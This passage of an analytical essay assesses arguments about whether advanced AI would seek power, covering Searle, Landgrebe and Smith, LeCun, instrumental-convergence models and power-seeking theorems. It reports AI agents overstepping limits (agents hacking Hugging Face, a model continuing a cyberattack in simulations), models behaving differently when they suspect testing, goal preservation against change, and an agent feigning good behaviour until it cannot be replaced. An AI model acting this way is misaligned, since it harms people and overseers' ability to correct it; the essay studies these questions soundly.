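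The fall could also have another cause. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall reflects better values. The result for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently when it believes that the consequences are real.

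None of these models is a superintelligence, and all the scenarios concern cybersecurity. A defender of Railton's hypothesis, or of the essay on truth, beauty and goodness, can say that good values will appear only at higher levels of ability. That may be true, but the defender should then say at what level values will start to improve and what conduct would show it, before anyone tests a model at that level.

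## Arguments that a machine cannot want power

People who argue about whether a superintelligence would be good usually assume that it would have goals. The American philosopher John Searle rejected that assumption. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books, he dismissed the danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves", arguing that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives. Other optimists accept that a machine could have goals, but see no reason why a clever machine would want to dominate anyone.

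### Searle on real motives

Searle relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980, the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle inferred that a computer understands nothing either, because it too only follows rules about symbols.

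In an exchange with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, he similarly distinguished the information in a conscious mind, which is there whatever anybody else thinks, from the information in a temperature gauge, which is there only because conscious people can read it. If the same holds for desires, a chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that we find it convenient to say so.

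Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A computer running a program is not conscious. (Philosophical)
2. Something that is not conscious has no real desires. (Philosophical)
3. Something with no real desires will not work towards our destruction unless a person sets it to do so. (Empirical)

Therefore, superintelligent computers will not destroy us by themselves.

Searle argued mainly for the first two premises. For the third, he said little more than that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". Malice does require a real motivation, but people who fear superintelligence mostly fear being killed, and a machine without malice could kill them too. Searle also granted that a conscious programmer could make robots that kill every human they recognize. So he accepted that a machine without real desires can carry out a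 lethal plan, and denied only that it could come up with one.

He might have answered that an unconscious machine can't *intentionally* set out to destroy us. If intention requires consciousness, this is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out the machine destroying us unintentionally.

### Two senses of "want"

Chalmers's subscripts help here:

- A system **wants₁** an outcome if it consciously desires it, or has some state that is about the outcome in its own right and not just because observers interpret it that way. (Philosophers call the second property original intentionality.)
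- A system **wants₂** an outcome if it tends to select actions that bring the outcome about, and selects different actions when circumstances change.

A chess program wants to win in the sense that it chooses moves that promote winning, whether or not it has any real desire to win. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person needs to know which outcomes Deep Blue promotes and how well, and can leave until later the question of whether it is really playing chess.

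The table shows what happens to Searle's argument when "want" keeps one meaning throughout.

| | "Want" means want₁ | "Want" means want₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Computers want nothing | True, if Searle is right about consciousness | False, since chess programs want₂ to win |
| What wants nothing will not work towards our destruction | Needs evidence about how such systems behave | True by definition |
| Result | No forecast without that evidence | No forecast, because a premise is false |

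The argument sounds convincing if we read the first row in the left column and the second row in the right column. Even a system that doesn't want₂ to cause harm can do so by accident. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, makes a similar distinction by putting a "z" (for "zombie") in front of the words that Searle won't apply to machines. A chess program adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give high scores to certain positions with both its rooks on the same file, and then start moving them there. No programmer told it to, so it has acquired a "z-desire" by itself. Häggström asks why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't likewise acquire a z-desire to wipe out humanity.

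Häggström also uses Searle's concession that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some humans could come to want everyone dead, and a computer that duplicated such a person's behaviour would come to want₂ it. Both of Häggström's arguments refute the claim that a machine *cannot* turn against us unprompted. But a preference about rooks is very different from a plan to kill everyone, and neither argument establishes how probable such a turn is.

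One can share Searle's low opinion of computers and still reject the third premise. Floridi thinks digital systems are "no cleverer than a toaster" and can't think or know anything, yet he thinks the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. Bostrom thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but he calls the question irrelevant to his book. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, objects to Searle's statement that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour "is irrelevant". The objection is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and he may have been right about that. But Hibbard is right that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

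### Would a machine without real motives give up?

A better reply for Searle's defenders is that real desires may do something that nothing else can. People who want something badly keep at it, notice opportunities nobody mentioned, and try another way when the first one fails. A program with no stake in the result might play excellent chess, where somebody else has fixed the rules and the aim, and still fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) discusses a lecture in which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that robots will not take over because they don't care. Even MIRI concedes that we may be unable to rule out that a machine would need humanlike consciousness to plan as well as we do.

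On this reply, systems that don't want₁ anything will want₂ things only briefly or in narrow settings. That may be true, but it is an empirical prediction that doesn't follow from the meaning of "desire". It is also awkward for Searle, because a machine that duplicated all our outward behaviour would duplicate our persistence too. He would have to say that nobody will manage to build such a machine in practice.

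By late 2026 there was some evidence against the prediction. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In simulations, Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project despite the evidence that its maintainer was a real person. If these systems have no real desires, they evidently don't need them to exceed the limits of an assignment. Anyone who concludes instead that they must have had real desires has given up Searle's view of computers.

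Both cases concern agents working on computer networks, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could pursue one aim for years, or in a factory. Someone can still make the prediction about those harder cases. They should then say how long, and across what range of tasks, a system would have to pursue an outcome before they would accept that it can do so without real motives.

### Landgrebe and Smith on impossibility

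Another argument from the nature of machines holds that none will ever be intelligent enough to take over. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the thesis of a book they first published in 2022, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is "mathematically impossible". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

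1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of that system. (Philosophical)
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings. (Empirical)
3. Nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of such a system. (Empirical)

Therefore, no machine will ever have general intelligence.

The mathematics concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as taking all the cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that is not ergodic, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players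 who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, while the median player has about 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their environments are non-ergodic in a much more unruly way, and that this undermines machine learning. Developers train a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* the right answer and ℓ the size of the error. This average is a good guide to future errors if the future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. If the world keeps producing situations of new kinds, a small error in training "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

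The lack of a mathematical guarantee doesn't prove that a machine will fail. Somebody who learned to drive in Lisbon has no such guarantee of driving well in Oslo, but will probably manage. The first premise is also doubtful if it means that a machine must reproduce how a human works to match what a human can do. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication impairs the mind, which suggests that a brain needs all its processes working properly. It doesn't follow that a machine would need the same processes, just as a jet can fly without being a good model of a bird.

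Their claim of necessity is also weaker than it sounds. They call it "modal and universal", but when physicists object that a brain is a physical system and a computer could therefore simulate it, they don't deny that this is possible in principle. They answer that a simulation would require the right equations and the initial quantum state of some 10²⁶ particles, and that nobody will ever get these, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". So "mathematically impossible" is the wrong label, because the premise that connects the theorems about ergodic processes to AI is a forecast of what engineers will fail to obtain.

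In their essay of 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect properly designed tests to show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) that are absent from their training material. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The problem had been open for more than 160 years, so the training material contained no proof to copy.

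Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a human took part, or that mathematics is an orderly domain and their thesis is about open-ended environments. The second reply is reasonable, but it narrows the prediction, because a new proof is a sequence of tokens that nobody had written before.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that tests of AI overstate its abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But some of those flaws made the test reject correct programs, so they would understate a model's ability. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that general intelligence is impossible.

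Landgrebe and Smith argue in an earlier chapter, *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, that an AI system "will never develop a will" because we can't model the will mathematically. They add that a will couldn't evolve in machines, since we can't recreate the environment and the ancestors that produced ours. Perhaps no machine will ever have a will like a human's, but nobody had to model the human will to make a chess program that wants₂ to win. Häggström's program acquired its preference about rooks from a numerical score and a lot of practice.

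### Intelligence without the urge to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith about what machines can do. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and adds that "we will still be their boss".

LeCun's main argument is that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by MIRI, likewise writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) attributes the human urge to dominate to evolution, which AI never went through. After founding his company AMI Labs, he told the Indian news site ThePrint that "the desire for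 domination in humans doesn't come from our intelligence".

Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't entail a wish to dominate, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible agents should agree. But they have shown only that an intelligent system doesn't necessarily seek power. The probability that it does could still be 1% or 99%. Restaurants don't have refrigerators by definition, but nearly all of them have one because refrigerators are useful for serving food. Power might be useful to AI systems in the same way, whatever their purpose.

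The point about evolution gives LeCun's argument more support, because it removes one cause of power-seeking. To conclude that power-seeking is unlikely, LeCun must also assume that nothing else in how people build and use AI will cause it. That assumption is empirical, and training on human writing is an obvious possible exception. If language models absorb human decency from our texts, as Heylighen hopes, they could also absorb ambition.

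LeCun has given several empirical reasons for his confidence. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the one at Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents had no urge to dominate but still broke into another company's systems while doing what they were told. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had warned of this in a reply to earlier sceptics, comparing AI to the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

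LeCun also calls such incidents "totally preventable". They may be, but preventable incidents still happen. To predict that these will stop, he would need evidence that companies will build better sandboxes, and he complains in the same interview that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

Less than two weeks later, LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. The first reason will no longer hold if machines become as intelligent as LeCun expects. The second applies more to a model's answers than to an agent's actions. The third is the most useful, since gradual progress would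 give people time to notice and correct bad behaviour in weaker systems. How much it helps depends on whether people do correct it, and on whether stronger systems go wrong in the same ways.

LeCun's confidence that we will remain in charge also depends on design. In *Learning Abstractions* he compares future AI systems to a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better at research than their boss. Human assistants accept direction partly because they need a salary and a reference, and a machine would need some other reason. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said it "might be dangerous" for a system to act when it can't predict the consequences. He thinks language models are poor at such predictions.

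He wants to replace them with systems that have a "world model", which predicts how the system's actions will change the world. People would specify a target state, and the system would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Such a machine wants₂ the target state almost by construction. If its world model predicts that taking control of something is the best way to reach the target, and nothing in its instructions counts against doing so, it will take control, even if it has no urge to dominate.

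## From the usefulness of power to the pursuit of power

The machine LeCun wants to build might take control of something to reach one particular target. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few things, such as survival, resources and control, help with so many targets that we can expect capable machines to pursue them, even if we don't know the machines' ultimate targets.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claimed that certain drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless something counteracts them. These include drives to survive, self-improve and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argued that a rational system will develop subgoals about resources, because most goals require physical and computational resources and an agent with more of them can usually get a better outcome.

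In his 2012 statement, Bostrom first claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He then uses the word "implying" to introduce his conclusion that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. He moves from what would help an agent to what it is likely to do, and "implying" suggests that this step needs no further premise.

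### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of Bostrom's statement and adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, the claims are:

- **Usefulness:** power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
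- **Catastrophic pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals overall, given how much weight each has.

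Thorstad's example leaves out the risk of getting caught. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Convergence?* that includes risk and effort. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

A simple formula shows what the usefulness claim leaves open. Suppose an agent chooses whichever option has the highest probability-weighted score on its scale of value. It is considering an attempt to gain power that would succeed with probability *p*. Success is worth *G* to the agent, failure would cost it *L*, and the attempt costs it *C* either way, including any harm to other things it values. It will make the attempt if

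*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*.

The usefulness claim is only that *G* is greater than zero. If *G* is 100, *L* is 50 and *C* is 5, the agent won't try with a 10 per cent chance of success (10 against 50), but it will with a 90 per cent chance (90 against 10). If it cares enough about the people it would harm to make *C* 200, it won't try even when success is certain. Thorstad is in this position outside the bank.

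The claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree needs still more support. Most people pursue money by working for a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

| Claim | Premise it needs | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Power raises the chance of success for most goals | Near-definitional or empirical, depending on what "power" means |
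| Pursuit | Agents see that power would help, and the expected gain outweighs the risks, the effort and the harm to their other goals | Empirical |
| Catastrophic pursuit | The gain still outweighs all of these when the price is the disempowerment of humanity | Empirical |

### Two meanings of "power"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes, writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and is so "almost by definition". Whether he is right depends on the definition:

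- **Power₁** is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.
- **Power₂** is control over people and resources.

Power₁ is useful by definition, because an ability to achieve one's goals helps one to achieve them. Gallow points out that the claim is therefore easy to establish and uninteresting. Having an ability can't hurt if it requires giving nothing up, but the same is true of an ability to dance the Macarena, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will dance it.

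The usefulness of power₂ depends on the goal. Gallow imagines an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources or advanced technology would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. The usefulness of power₂ also depends on the AI's surroundings. A warehouse AI that needs more forklifts may get them sooner by asking the manager than by taking over the company's bank account, which could lead the manager to switch the AI off. Omohundro's premises contain the words "most" and "usually", which describe how often something happens. The premises are plausible, because a great many goals take energy, materials or computing time, but they aren't true by definition.

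An argument can start with power₁ and end with power₂:

1. Power is useful for almost any goal.
2. Taking over data centres and governments would give an AI power.
3. Therefore, taking over data centres and governments would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

If "power" means power₁ in both premises, the second premise means that the takeover would make this AI better able to achieve its goals. That is no longer obvious, and it is false of the milk-delivery AI. If "power" means power₂ in both premises, the first premise needs evidence. The argument seems to need no evidence because we read "power" as power₁ in the first premise and as power₂ in the second.

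The word "incentive" can lead to a similar mistake. Gallow notes that when somebody says an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, they may mean that the resources would be valuable to the AI if it had them, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. People tend to argue for the first claim and then conclude the second.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means raising its chances, for example, then whether an action is useful depends on what we compare it with. Seizing the bank account might give the warehouse AI a better chance of getting its forklifts than doing nothing would, but a worse chance than asking would.

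Some researchers use "power" in another sense, to mean having more options. This definition doesn't mention the agent's goals, so it isn't true by definition that power in this sense is useful. It is also precise enough for mathematics.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow grants defenders of instrumental convergence two large assumptions. The first is that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires and pursues them rationally. The second is that we should think of those desires as a random sample from all the desires she could have. In his model, a "world" is a complete way things might turn out, including what Sia does. He assumes that how much we expect her to like a world is the same for every world, that she is as likely to like a world a given amount more than we expect as that much less, and that we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she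 likes another.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. If one plan involves acquiring resources and the other doesn't, the probability that she prefers the first is 50 per cent.

When she has more than two options, Gallow finds three biases. If her desires for different worlds follow the same normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain may be wonderful or terrible by her lights, whereas an act that could lead to many worlds averages them, so it tends to be mediocre and is less often the best one. If σ is the standard deviation of her desire for a single world, and an act leads to each possible world *w* with probability *p*(*w*), the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

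σ √(Σ *p*(*w*)²).

This is σ when the outcome is certain and σ/2 when four outcomes are equally likely. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has three acts to choose from, and the probabilities that she chooses each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

She is also likely to preserve her desires in many simple decisions. Suppose that tomorrow she will choose between A and B, and that if she changes her desires today, she will certainly choose B. Changing them leads to one known world, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two others. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability two thirds.

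Finally, she favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first day's prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she will wait.

This last bias can lead Sia to risk death, so it is not a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because playing may lead to further choices, and randomly chosen desires are as likely to favour a world in which she dies as any other.

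Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. A bias can make one outcome more likely than another without making either likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that the test should be whether most of the best plans *begin* with something like improving technology, not how complete plans compare. The two tests differ in Gallow's own prize example, where either of any two plans is equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. The reader described a world of a thousand numbers, which an agent can alter over a million steps. Gallow answered that he had no idea which of the biases he had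 described would be stronger there, because improving technology may open up more plans but may also leave more to chance.

The reader then adjusted the example so that neither bias applied. An ordinary action changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends the first step improving its technology, each later action changes a number by 0.1, and it has as many actions to choose from as before. An agent that wants to raise one of the numbers as far as possible can add 10,000 without the technology and 99,999.9 with it. An agent that wants to lower the number as far as possible gains just as much.

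This looks like instrumental convergence, and Gallow's assumptions exclude it. He assumes that how much Sia desires one world is independent of how much she desires a similar one, but an agent that wants a number to rise likes 1,001 slightly more than 1,000. If the goals of real AI systems are more like that, having larger effects on the world is useful for many of those goals. How many is an empirical question, because some goals are different. For example, an agent that wants the number to rise by exactly 0.03 has no use for the technology.

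### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He too assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and also that it is certain its goals won't change. In his model, the agent has finitely many choices and there are at least three possible final outcomes. We know almost nothing about how the agent values these outcomes, except that it isn't indifferent among all of them. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and we can't rule out any assignment of values. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He aims for a more general result than the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which concern agents that maximize rewards over time. Thorstad also disputes those theorems.

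Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose position X offers every distribution that position Y does, and some others. A random agent is then more likely to choose X than Y, though the probability may be only slightly above 50 per cent. If X lets the agent adjust every distribution in Y in any direction, the agent will choose X with probability 1, because it can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

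This gives some support to the idea that survival is a convergent goal. A living agent can usually do nothing, which would have the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. It can also do other things, so survival offers at least as many distributions. But this argument assumes that doing nothing and being destroyed have the same outcome. In Gallow's model they don't, because his worlds include what Sia does and what happens to her. An agent that cares about how it reaches an outcome might dislike taking control even when control would get it everything else it wanted. Tarsney admits that he has set such preferences aside, but suggests that they may not matter much if we know nothing about the agent, since it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

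In real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more, because doing one thing usually rules out another. Tarsney proves that no broader measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

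| Agent | Can eliminate one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If most agents are easy to please, most will choose the power to eliminate. If most are hard to please, most will choose the power to favour. We can't work out which is the case by assuming that we know almost nothing about their goals. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power "derived purely from first principles or conceptual analysis" will either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict choices. We can therefore prove that power is useful in some situations, but in others we need to know how the agents got their goals.

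The thesis is more predictive when absolute power is available. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get its favourite, so no position could be better for it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks most agents of the kind he describes would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking power were very large. In the formula above, *G* is then close to its maximum, and the decision depends on *p*, *L* and *C*. But if future AI systems have many rivals, as powerful people do now, they may be unable to get anything close to absolute power, and the thesis may be of little use in predicting their behaviour.

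An agent could gain even absolute power without taking any from us. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. The situation would be very different if people and AI systems wanted different things and didn't defer to each other. So we need a premise about conflict to conclude that humans lose power when an AI has it.

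### The timing problem

Bostrom lists preserving final goals as one of his convergent instrumental goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. She worked towards the goal while she had it, so according to Southan and colleagues,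 she never failed to take a required means to a goal that she had.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the best reply. Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Being irrational about means consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, and pressing the button is one of them here. It doesn't consist in failing to achieve the goal, which may happen much later or be bad luck.

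Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will lack the means later, but say "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". They reason that as long as Marian has a goal, she hasn't abandoned it, so abandoning it can't be why she fails to achieve it. I think the critic's reply still holds if Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue, because losing her interest in the wall doesn't make it any bluer. If her goal were only to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time, she would have no reason to press the button, and might prefer to acquire a goal that was easier to satisfy.

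The difference is in how an agent scores the future. Let *V*₀ be its present values, *V*ₜ its values at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world then. An agent that maximizes the expected value of Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges the future by its present values and will usually protect them. If it instead maximizes the expected value of Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), it judges each moment by the values it will have then, and may welcome a change in them. Both kinds of agent pursue goals, so knowing that an AI will have goals isn't enough to tell which kind it will be.

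There is another way to resist the argument. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If so, Marian might be irrational over the two days even if we can't find the moment when she went wrong.

Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons. He doesn't claim that AIs will abandon their goals. So even if the timing argument is sound, a forecast that most advanced AIs will protect their goals can still hold if it is based on evidence about how people build AIs.

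### What training and competition could add

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept nearly everything so far. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as the argument that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions". Carlsmith says that agents pursuing problematic objectives will *generally* have incentives to gain power, *other things equal*. A milk-delivery AI doesn't refute either claim, and neither does Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, because that refusal depends on a concern for other people that an AI might lack.

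The defenders need reasons to expect that other things will be close enough to equal, and the way companies build AI systems offers some. Companies want agents that can carry out long, complicated tasks, because such agents can replace human labour, so they reward agents for finishing these tasks. If more computing time, better information or wider access helps an agent finish, and nobody penalizes it for getting these in the wrong way, training will favour agents that seek them. As agents become more capable, their chance of success, *p*, also rises on many tasks. Gallow warns that we can't assume the *costs* will fall, because what counts as a cost depends on what the agent wants, but *p* isn't a cost, so this warning doesn't apply to it.

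Thorstad's main reply is that the danger depends on how misaligned an AI is. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To pursue power catastrophically, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh our disempowerment. In the formula, *C* would have to be far too small, or *G* enormous.

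Thorstad considers whether training could produce such an AI by accident. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He also discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers train systems on a much wider range of situations.

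GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understands what we object to, but weaker evidence about what a system will do in the middle of a task. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 continued an attack that it usually recognized as harmful when asked. Training on a vast range of text didn't prevent this, though the attack was far less serious than disempowering humanity.

Thorstad may also require the argument for catastrophe to show more than it needs to. The catastrophic claim, as he states it, is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's premise, which Thorstad sets out, is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1 per cent chance of seeking control over humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real systems wouldn't be independent,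 since companies use similar data and methods, so the true figure could be much lower. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Competition might then make rare cases of power-seeking important. If one AI gathers resources and copies itself while the others don't, it will gain influence at their expense, even if its goals were unusual to begin with. This argument requires that the ambitious system can outgrow the people and other AI systems that would want to stop it, but not that most possible goals, or even most actual systems, favour the pursuit of power. Competition between companies may also discourage power-seeking, since customers have a good reason to replace an AI agent that keeps taking accounts and servers without permission. That protects us only if customers notice, and an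 agent capable of taking control would have a reason to behave well until customers could no longer switch.

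## What the power-seeking theorems and the argument from the space of plans establish

People can prove theorems about power if they take it to mean having more options and define "options" and "most goals" exactly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) does this, and proves that certain symmetries in an agent's environment are enough to make the best strategies tend towards power. Most later power-seeking theorems build on those in this paper. These theorems follow necessarily from their assumptions, so they need no evidence from machines. A forecast about an AI system also needs the bridge premise that the system and the process that produced it satisfy the assumptions.

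### A robot at a door

Suppose a robot stands at a door. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can enter a room and then settle permanently at a workbench or a window. There are five *states*: at the door, off, in the room, at the bench and at the window. A *policy* specifies what the robot does in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy collects the most total discounted reward. If γ is close to 1, that total depends almost entirely on the state in which the robot ends up.

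Turner and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s* under the reward function *R*. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward merely for being in *s*. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

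Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Being off then has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets the reward of a single state, which averages 1/2. Being in the room has a power of 2/3, because the robot can take the better of two rewards, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function we consider puts all the reward on being off, then being off has the most power.

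It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power of this kind. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures how good an agent's best option is on average, not how often the action leading there is best. So a theorem has to establish when actions that lead to more power are also more likely to be optimal.

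### What "most" counts

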